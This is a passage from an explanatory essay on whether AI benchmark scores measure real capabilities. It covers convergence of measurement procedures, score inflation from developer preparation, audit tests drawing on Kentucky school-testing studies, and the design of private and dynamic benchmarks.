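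| Procedure | Faults repaired by first model (%) | Faults repaired by second model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 30 | 70 |
| Engineers' review | 31 | 46 |
| No return of the fault within a year | 29 | 44 |

All three procedures show the first model repairing about 30% of these faults, which is good evidence of a stable fact about the model. After the training, the other two procedures both give about 45%, but the hidden tests give a different result. The training has made the hidden tests unreliable, but the fact they were supposed to measure still exists, and the training has also produced a real gain of about 15 points.

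The argument has a limited scope. A gap of 15 points here means 15 more faults in every hundred, but it doesn't mean the second model is 50% more capable. Isaac also excludes procedures that only put things in order, so agreement between rankings of models isn't the kind of convergence he means.

The larger problem is that a developer who knows about all three procedures can train a model to do well on each, whereas nobody had adjusted matter to make Perrin's and Millikan's values for Avogadro's number agree. This matters less if a procedure is hard to satisfy without doing the work it tests. For example, it is difficult to see how a model could keep a fault from returning for a year without repairing it.

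Isaac also discusses official world time, a case closer to benchmarks. It is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and clocks that have agreed better with past averages get more weight. The philosopher Eran Tal took its stability to be primarily a fact about the clocks. Isaac replies that no committee can decree that clocks agree, and that laboratories also check them against caesium atoms. An index of benchmarks that gave more weight to the tests that agreed with the rest would work in a similar way. It would have to be checked against some record of how models perform outside the tests, as the clocks are checked against caesium.

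### Zhao: judge the use first

In 2023 the philosopher Zhao proposed a "validity-first" account, which starts from what a test is for. The other accounts discussed so far start from what a test measures, or deny that there is anything to measure. On Zhao's account, evaluators first ask whether the results are useful for a particular purpose. If many tests prove useful, researchers can build a theory to explain why, and the theory may include an unobserved attribute. They have grounds for claiming that the attribute exists only if the theory is powerful enough.

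A customer survey shows why it can help to ask whether a measure makes useful predictions before asking whether it measures an exact quantity. A company can find out whether its survey predicts which changes to its service will increase profits. Showing that each customer has an exact degree of satisfaction would be much harder, and the company may never need to do so.

Zhao also uses a case from the education researcher Shepard about the MCAT, the American medical school admissions test. Suppose students drop humanities courses to prepare for it, and the scores then become worse at predicting who will do well in medical school. Someone who ties validity to a real attribute seems to have to say either that the test's validity changed although the test didn't, or that the test was never valid. If validity means usefulness for a purpose, the case isn't puzzling, because a change in how students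 prepare can change how useful the scores are.

Suppose a company finds that scores on a software-repair benchmark predict how many of a model's repairs its own staff accept. The benchmark is then valid for choosing a model. If developers start training for it and the scores stop predicting acceptance, the company can conclude that the benchmark is no longer valid for this purpose, without deciding whether "the ability to repair software" was ever a real attribute.

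But a realist can reply that the causes of variation in MCAT scores can change. Differences in aptitude may have produced most of the variation before students changed their courses, and differences in preparation may have produced most of it afterwards.

Zhao's stronger evidence comes from cases where measuring changes the world. German foresters, for example, planted forests that were easier to count and manage. Their counts became more accurate partly because they had made the forests fit the method. The method therefore had a causal effect on the forests, but the number of trees in a planted forest is as much a fact as in a wild one. The foresters may have weakened the connection between how easy a forest is to count and how healthy it is. For benchmarks, the example bears on what people infer from scores and gives no reason to deny that capabilities exist.

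The validity-first approach is least helpful when evaluators can't wait to see how a model performs in use. A company can try out a repair model and see what its staff think. But a government needs to know whether a model could help criminals attack computer networks before any attacks happen, so it has to rely on tests in controlled settings and on a theory of why their results should carry over. Even the company needs some idea of why its benchmark worked to know whether it will still work after the next round of training.

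### Predicting success on new tasks

If capabilities are more than test results, a model's results on some tasks should help predict its results on others. An average score predicts them poorly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% score on AIME problems, which is the same whether the next problem is very easy or very hard.

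The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands, on scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other things that make a question harder. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with people's.

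Next they ran 15 models on the questions. For each scale, they plotted how a model's success changed with the level of demand, and used the curve to estimate its ability. Together, these estimates form a profile that can be compared with the demands of a new question. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. For more exact predictions, they trained a separate program, called an assessor, on the demand ratings and the models' results.

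The two remaining scales address problems that distort ordinary scores. *Atypicality* rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. *Volume* rates how much work a question bundles together. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, though none is harder than the others. The assessor also accounts for how easy the answer is to guess.

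These scales have an advantage over statistical methods that extract abilities from the scores alone, because with those methods a model's estimated ability depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the study. Zhou and colleagues rate the questions by their content, so adding a sixteenth model wouldn't change the profiles of the first fifteen.

The assessor predicted individual results better than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not trained on. This is hard to reconcile with strict operationalism. If each benchmark defined a separate concept, we would have no reason to expect a profile from one set of benchmarks to help predict results on another.

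It is less clear how much the assessor's success reveals about capabilities. Zhou and colleagues expect atypicality, volume and ease of guessing to account for an important share of the predictability, so some of that success may have little to do with reasoning or knowledge. The models' developers may also have already known the benchmarks that were held out from the assessor. Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, but good predictions alone don't establish causation. To test the causal claim, someone could train a model to reason better and see whether it improves mainly on questions that demand more reasoning than it could manage before.

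### The common factor across benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in 1904. Children who were good at judging pitch tended to be good at judging brightness and weight, which he attributed to general intelligence. Capability indices such as Epoch's depend on the same kind of pattern, since one number can summarise many benchmarks only if their scores mostly rise and fall together.

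The strength of the pattern depends on how closely the tests agree. If *k* tests all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the share of the variation in standardised scores that a single factor can account for is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

With 24 tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 52%.

A large common factor doesn't have to be a single ability. Developers with more computation may improve many separate skills at once, much as rich countries tend to have more hospitals and more airports, though building an airport doesn't produce a hospital. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that a factor which explains differences between people doesn't by itself support causal claims about processes within one person. Likewise, a factor that explains differences between 61 models doesn't show that training one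 of them on mathematics will improve its performance in medicine.

Matching results from two tests also count as agreement only if there is some reason to think the tests measure the same thing. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37.

### When training could create the agreement

Developers might have produced the common factor themselves. If some of them prepare their models for every major benchmark and others prepare for none, the prepared models will score higher on all the tests. The tests will then produce similar rankings, even if the preparation taught the models only test-specific skills.

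Adding more benchmarks wouldn't help if developers knew about those too. If all the benchmarks share an error, their agreement can't reveal it, and the same is true of the methods for finding Avogadro's number.

An invented example shows how far agreement between tests can mislead. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of its capability, its general level of preparation for benchmarks, and an error that is independent for each test. These three components are independent of one another, and capability and error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If all models are equally prepared, any two tests correlate at 0.5, and the average of 24 tests correlates with capability at 0.98.

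When preparation varies between models, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the tests agree much better but measure capability much worse. The correlation between tests rises to 0.83 and the share of the common factor rises from 52% to 84%, while the correlation between the average score and capability falls to 0.45.

Someone who saw only the 24 sets of scores couldn't detect this, because the same correlation of 0.83 would appear if preparation were equal and the models differed more in capability, with a standard deviation of about 22 points instead of 10.

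A new test can separate the two explanations if it requires the same capability but no developer has prepared for it. Its format and marking should also be different, so that habits learned for the old tests don't help. Evaluators would first use the old average to predict each model's score on the new test. If the old factor was all capability, the old average should have a correlation of about 0.91 with the new scores. If it was mostly preparation, as in the second case, the correlation should be only about 0.31, and the most heavily prepared models should fall furthest below their predicted scores.

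A low correlation could also mean that the new test measures a different capability. To check this, the evaluators could compute the correlation separately for models whose developers are known not to have prepared for the old benchmarks. If the correlation is high for those models but low for the rest, preparation is the likely cause. If it is low for both groups, the new test probably does measure a different capability.

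## What tests kept outside the loop can show

An audit test is a second test of the same capability, one that nobody has prepared for. Audit scores should rise if training for the first test improved the capability, and stay about the same if it improved only skills specific to that test. The best-known examples come from American schools. Their position resembles that of AI developers because states judge schools by their test scores and teachers know roughly what the next test will look like.

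### Kentucky's gains on two tests

In the early 1990s, Kentucky used a test called KIRIS to hold its schools accountable. Its pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that schools had much less reason to prepare for. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1998) examined whether the state's large gains on KIRIS reflected real learning.

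The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) summarises their results. Fourth-grade reading scores rose very quickly on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994, with no matching gain on NAEP. According to Education Week (2008), NAEP reading scores fell slightly. In mathematics, NAEP scores rose about a quarter as much as KIRIS scores. High-school pupils' large KIRIS gains in both subjects did not show up on the ACT, a college admissions test.

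The reading result is easy to interpret, and Koretz called the gains on the state test "bogus". The mathematics result needs more care. Let *q* be the share of the gain on the first test that reflects real capability, as in the small model of benchmark training, and let λ be the share of a real gain that carries over to the audit test. If both tests use comparable scales, then

$$\frac{\text{gain on audit test}}{\text{gain on first test}} = \lambda q$$

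A ratio of a quarter means that a quarter of the KIRIS gain was real if real learning carries over completely to the other test, or half if only half of it carries over. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, warn that even meaningful gains usually carry over incompletely, because the two tests serve different purposes. They conclude that a simple comparison of trends is useful only when the difference is very large.

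Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* makes a similar objection to a study of Texas. It argues that pupils can be expected to gain more on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a more general one. This objection is weaker for Kentucky, because the designers of KIRIS had partly followed NAEP's framework. Kentucky's mathematics gains on NAEP were similar to those in other states, so its pupils might have gained as much without KIRIS.

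In a survey of Kentucky teachers, more than half said that familiarity with KIRIS had contributed a great deal to their schools' gains, and more than half said the same of practice tests and preparation materials. Only 16% said the same of broad improvements in knowledge and skill.

Kentucky is an extreme case. Between 2003 and 2007, scores on state tests and NAEP mostly rose together, though NAEP gains tended to be smaller. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, the economist Brian Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. Rising scores usually seem to combine a real gain with some inflation.

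An evaluator can write an audit test today and give it to both this year's language model and last year's, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change. This measures progress without reusing old questions. Auditors of schools can't do the same. Kentucky's fourth-graders of 1992, for example, were two years older by 1994, so nobody could use a new fourth-grade test to compare them fairly with that year's fourth-graders. Comparing models this way requires the developer to keep the old weights and let evaluators use them.

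### How an audit test should differ from the original

The National Research Council describes four stages in making a test. Designers choose the part of a subject to assess, list the content and skills to cover, specify how many questions of each type to include, and write the questions. An audit test can differ from the original at any stage, but it detects only the kinds of preparation that those differences make useless.

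GSM1k kept the format and subject of GSM8K, so it could reveal memorised answers but not score gains from practising that kind of question. NAEP differed from KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, in more ways, so it could also reveal gains from practising the state's question formats.

An audit may also need to cover material that the first test leaves out. Suppose a test covers three-quarters of a subject, and teachers move lessons from the untested quarter to the rest. If pupils gain 8 points on the tested material and lose 12 on the untested material, their average gain across the subject is

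$$0.75 \times 8 - 0.25 \times 12 = 3$$

The pupils' test scores rose by 8 points, and new questions on the same material would show the same gain because the pupils did learn that material. The mistake is to claim that they improved by 8 points in the whole subject.

Gains can be specific to one test. Four years after an American school district introduced a new test, researchers gave pupils the old one again. Performance had risen on the new test since its introduction but had fallen on the old one. According to the National Research Council, this supports the view that early gains on a new test come from growing familiarity with its format and content. Scores on state tests typically rise for three or four years and then level off.

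Koretz explains in Education Week (2008) why new questions do not prevent score inflation. Teachers need to know something about the coming test to prepare pupils in ways that inflate scores, and its content, format, style or scoring is usually predictable. Some questions repeat the previous year's with a few details changed. Koretz also points out that scores can become inflated even when everything on the test is worth learning, if teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from the scores.

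Koretz and Béguin have explored tests that include a component for detecting score inflation. A benchmark could, for instance, include 80 problems in its usual format and 20 on the same content in formats that change every year. If a new model gains 15 points on the usual problems and 4 on the others, most of its gain probably depends on the format. The 20 problems would give only a rough estimate for any one model, but an evaluator could combine the results of many models.

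### Private, new, renewed and unsolved problems

Designers of AI benchmarks have several ways to keep a test away from developers. Each does something different to the three routes by which results return to development:

| Design | Training data | Choice among models | Prompts and scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items, used repeatedly | Keeps out the items, but not similar exercises | Open if developers see scores before release | Open if developers see scores before release |
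| New items, used once after development ends | Keeps out the items, but not similar exercises | Closed | Closed if the developer has also fixed the setup |
| Items renewed each round | Keeps out each new batch, but not similar exercises | Closed for the new batch, open for items still in use | Closed for the new batch, open for items still in use |
| Problems with no known answer | Leaves no answers to memorise, but allows practice on similar problems | Open if the developer can check attempts and try again | Open if the developer can check attempts and try again |

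*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, which combines several of these and is modelled on supervised exams such as the American SAT. The questions stay secret until the test begins. Every model runs in the same sealed environment, so developers cannot use special scaffolds and models cannot look up solutions. After each round, the organisers permanently retire a fixed share of the questions from scoring and may publish them for research.

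To let outsiders check a secret test, contributors publish a cryptographic hash of their questions and answers in advance. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and even a small change to the text changes the hash. When the organisers later reveal some of the questions, anyone can confirm that nobody altered them after seeing the results. Hashing doesn't show that the questions are good, so Wohnig and colleagues also want reviewers to judge their originality, difficulty and bias. They have built a prototype of PeerBench, but the argument for it rests on its design, not on evidence that its scores predict performance elsewhere.

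Replacing the questions makes scores harder to compare between rounds, because a lower score could mean that the new questions are harder. Running old checkpoints on the new questions solves this problem if the checkpoints are available. Otherwise the organisers have to reuse some questions, which gives those questions more time to leak.

Evaluators can also use problems with no known answer. If nobody has proved a mathematical conjecture, a model can't have memorised the proof, and sometimes a program can check a proposed one. Solving such a problem is strong evidence of what the model and its tools can do. The evaluator still has to search for earlier solutions, because a problem that experts list as open may have an answer in a paper they overlooked.

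Failure on an unsolved problem is much weaker evidence than success, since the problem may be too hard for anyone or have no solution. Solving three of 60 problems chosen in advance gives a success rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%, but no rate can be calculated if the three solutions were selected from an unknown number of attempts. To compare models, an evaluator would need to fix both the list of problems and the computing budget before starting.

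Scientists can test a model on research questions they have answered but not yet published. They can compare the model's work with their own, and the answers aren't on the internet. But scientists have limited time, so these tests tend to be small, and a scientist may mark down a sound approach because it differs from their own.

### What gets out of a private test

Publishing a score reveals something about a test even if the questions stay secret. A score on 500 yes-or-no questions can take 501 values, so it carries at most about 9 bits of information, while the answers contain up to 500 bits. A single score therefore reveals little about the answers, but repeated scores reveal more, which is why the Ladder limits what participants learn from each submission.

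Developers can adapt a model to a test without seeing the answers. If a developer compares two training recipes in each of ten rounds and always keeps the one with the higher score, the scores determine which of 1,024 possible sequences of choices the developer makes. The developer will have kept some recipes because they happened to suit the test's 500 questions.

More detailed reports leak more information about the test to developers. Wohnig and colleagues recommend separate scores for areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, which would help customers choose a model. Developers could also use these scores to direct training at a model's weak areas, which may improve the capability itself or only skill specific to the test.

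A test's format is hard to keep secret, because people need to know what the test contains to interpret its scores. A developer may need only a description and one sample question to produce thousands of similar exercises.

The questions can also leak during the test. When an evaluator tests a closed model through its developer's ordinary service, every question passes through the developer's computers. The developer may promise not to keep them, but outsiders usually can't verify that. An evaluator who calls a test private should therefore say who has had access to the questions and solutions, including any developer that helped pay for them.

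Wohnig and colleagues object that private benchmarks give their owners sole control over the tasks, the scoring and who may take part. If a private test had faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, its owner might be the only one able to find them. Publishing retired questions lets outsiders look for such faults, but only after people have used the scores.

### Benchmarks that collect models' failures

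Designers can also keep a test difficult by choosing questions that current models get wrong. According to Wohnig and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam chose five models and kept only questions that all five failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model. For example, if two equally good models each solve half of all problems, a test made up only of problems that the first solves and the second fails would give the first 100% and the second 0%.

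Dynamic benchmarks repeat this kind of selection. In each round, people find questions that the latest model gets wrong and add them to the data, and developers train another model on the enlarged set. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask whether models keep improving as the rounds continue.

They assume that the questions have correct answers and that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. They also assume annotators can find the full range of each model's mistakes. In the basic version, each round's data are an equal mixture of the starting data and the failures of every model so far. The final system takes a majority vote among the models.

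If ε is zero, three rounds are enough for perfection. Each new model correctly answers every question that an earlier model failed, so at most one of the three models fails on any question, and the other two outvote it.

If ε is 1%, the models can share a few mistakes. Suppose the starting data is representative of all the questions of interest. The first model fails on at most 1% of questions, and those failures make up half of the second round's data. The second model gets at most 1% of that data wrong, so it fails on at most 2% of the first model's failures. Both models therefore fail on at most 0.02% of questions. The same reasoning gives at most 0.03% for the first and third models and 0.06% for the second and third. The vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of questions, compared with up to 1% for the first model.

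In general, three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε², but more rounds may not reduce it further. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there are cases in which the error is at least ε²/8. The error persists because a later model may lose skills that earlier rounds had taught. After 20 models, the data have 21 equal parts, so a model with an overall error rate of 1% could get 21% of one part wrong.

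The proof concerns a worst case, so the researchers also ran simulations on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the examples an initial model had classified correctly, so zero error was possible. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that started badly tended to stay bad, however long they continued.

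The organisers can reduce the error further, to order ε³, by treating the vote of three models as a single model, collecting its failures, and repeating the whole procedure until they have three such votes to combine. This takes nine rounds of model building. The researchers had hoped that a second layer would square the error again, to order ε⁴, but they prove that it can't guarantee this.

Wrong labels cause a worse problem because mislabeled questions are overrepresented among a model's failures. Suppose 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have random labels, and a model gets 99% of the other 960 right. It will fail on about 20 of the 40 and about 10 of the 960. The randomly labeled questions are 4% of the set but about two-thirds of the failures. Shirali and colleagues prove that such questions can come to make up a large share of a dynamic benchmark. OpenAI found many faulty problems among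 o3's failures on SWE-bench Verified, which fits this pattern.

In the theory, the measure of success is a model's error on a fixed population of questions, not its score on the changing benchmark. A dynamic benchmark can help developers build better models, but its scores don't show how much better they are, because each round uses different questions, selected against particular models. Measuring the improvement requires a separate test that the organisers didn't build from the models' failures.

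### Validity as something that runs out

*The Benchmark Ceiling* treats validity as a stock that benchmark designers have to replenish. In its basic equation, a score depends on a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise, with the noise divided by the benchmark's validity *B*:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{bias} + \frac{\text{noise}}{B}$$

If *B* halves, the typical size of the noise doubles. *B* is a weighted sum of the contributions of all the questions, and a question of difficulty θ contributes

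$$\phi(\theta - c)(1-z)$$

Here *c* is the capability of the best models, and φ is highest when a question's difficulty matches that capability. The exposure *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well developers or models can predict the question. A question at the ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.3 contributes 70% as much as it would if it were completely new.

A benchmark can therefore lose validity in two ways. Using it raises *z*, because questions leak and developers learn the format. As models improve, *c* also rises, and the questions become too easy to separate the best models. This second problem affects even a test that nobody has used. Models exceeded the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, less than eighteen months after its release.

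These two losses have different consequences, but the single quantity *B* does not distinguish between them. Progress mainly makes a test less useful for ranking the leading models, while exposure also weakens claims about how capable those models are. In the equation, a higher *B* reduces only the noise, so a benchmark with a large stock of validity could still overstate every model's quality.

Replacing leaked questions also costs less than keeping a benchmark hard enough for improving models. Designers can replace leaked questions with new ones of the same difficulty, which many people can write. As models improve, however, designers need harder questions, and fewer and fewer people can write them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* assumes that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. In support, it cites data from the labour platform micro1 on the premium paid for expert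 judgment.

The model also predicts that private companies will spend too little on valid tests, because most of the benefit goes to others. If a company receives a fifth of the benefit, it will stop spending when another dollar would still bring society five dollars' worth of better information. *The Benchmark Ceiling* therefore recommends public or partly public funding, with protected pools of live questions. It also recommends keeping the questions secret but publishing the procedures for making and scoring them.

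### Audit tests with consequences

An audit works because developers haven't prepared for it, and they have less reason to prepare when the result has no consequences. But people commission audits to act on the results. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes NAEP as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes". In 1983, NAEP results helped support *A Nation at Risk*, a report that called for reform of American schools. Publishing the results also puts pressure on states, even without formal penalties.

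Ho and Polikoff criticise the practice of establishing a test's validity first and leaving others to consider its use in accountability later. Evidence gathered when little depends on a test is not enough to justify using it when a lot does. Similarly, if a benchmark's designers checked it only on models built before developers knew about it, they need new evidence once developers start to aim for high scores.

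Keeping the results secret would remove the incentive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Grunberg and Modigliani's distinction between private predictions, which can't influence events, and public ones, which can. A secret score gives developers nothing to react to, but customers can't use it either. A regulator could instead publish only whether a model passed. This reveals less than a score, though a developer that fails still learns something and may try again.

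If the developer fixed the weights and the setup before the audit, publishing the result can affect only the developer's next model. A test can therefore be outside the loop for this year's model but not for next year's, so evaluators need tests that are new to each model.

Auditors could make each test less predictable by drawing one format at random for each audit, for example from a pool of 50. A developer who trains for a single format and gains 10 points on it can then expect to gain only 0.2 points on the next audit, while a real improvement that carries over to every format counts in full. The formats must not share a marking flaw and must differ in more than appearance, or training for one will raise scores on the others.
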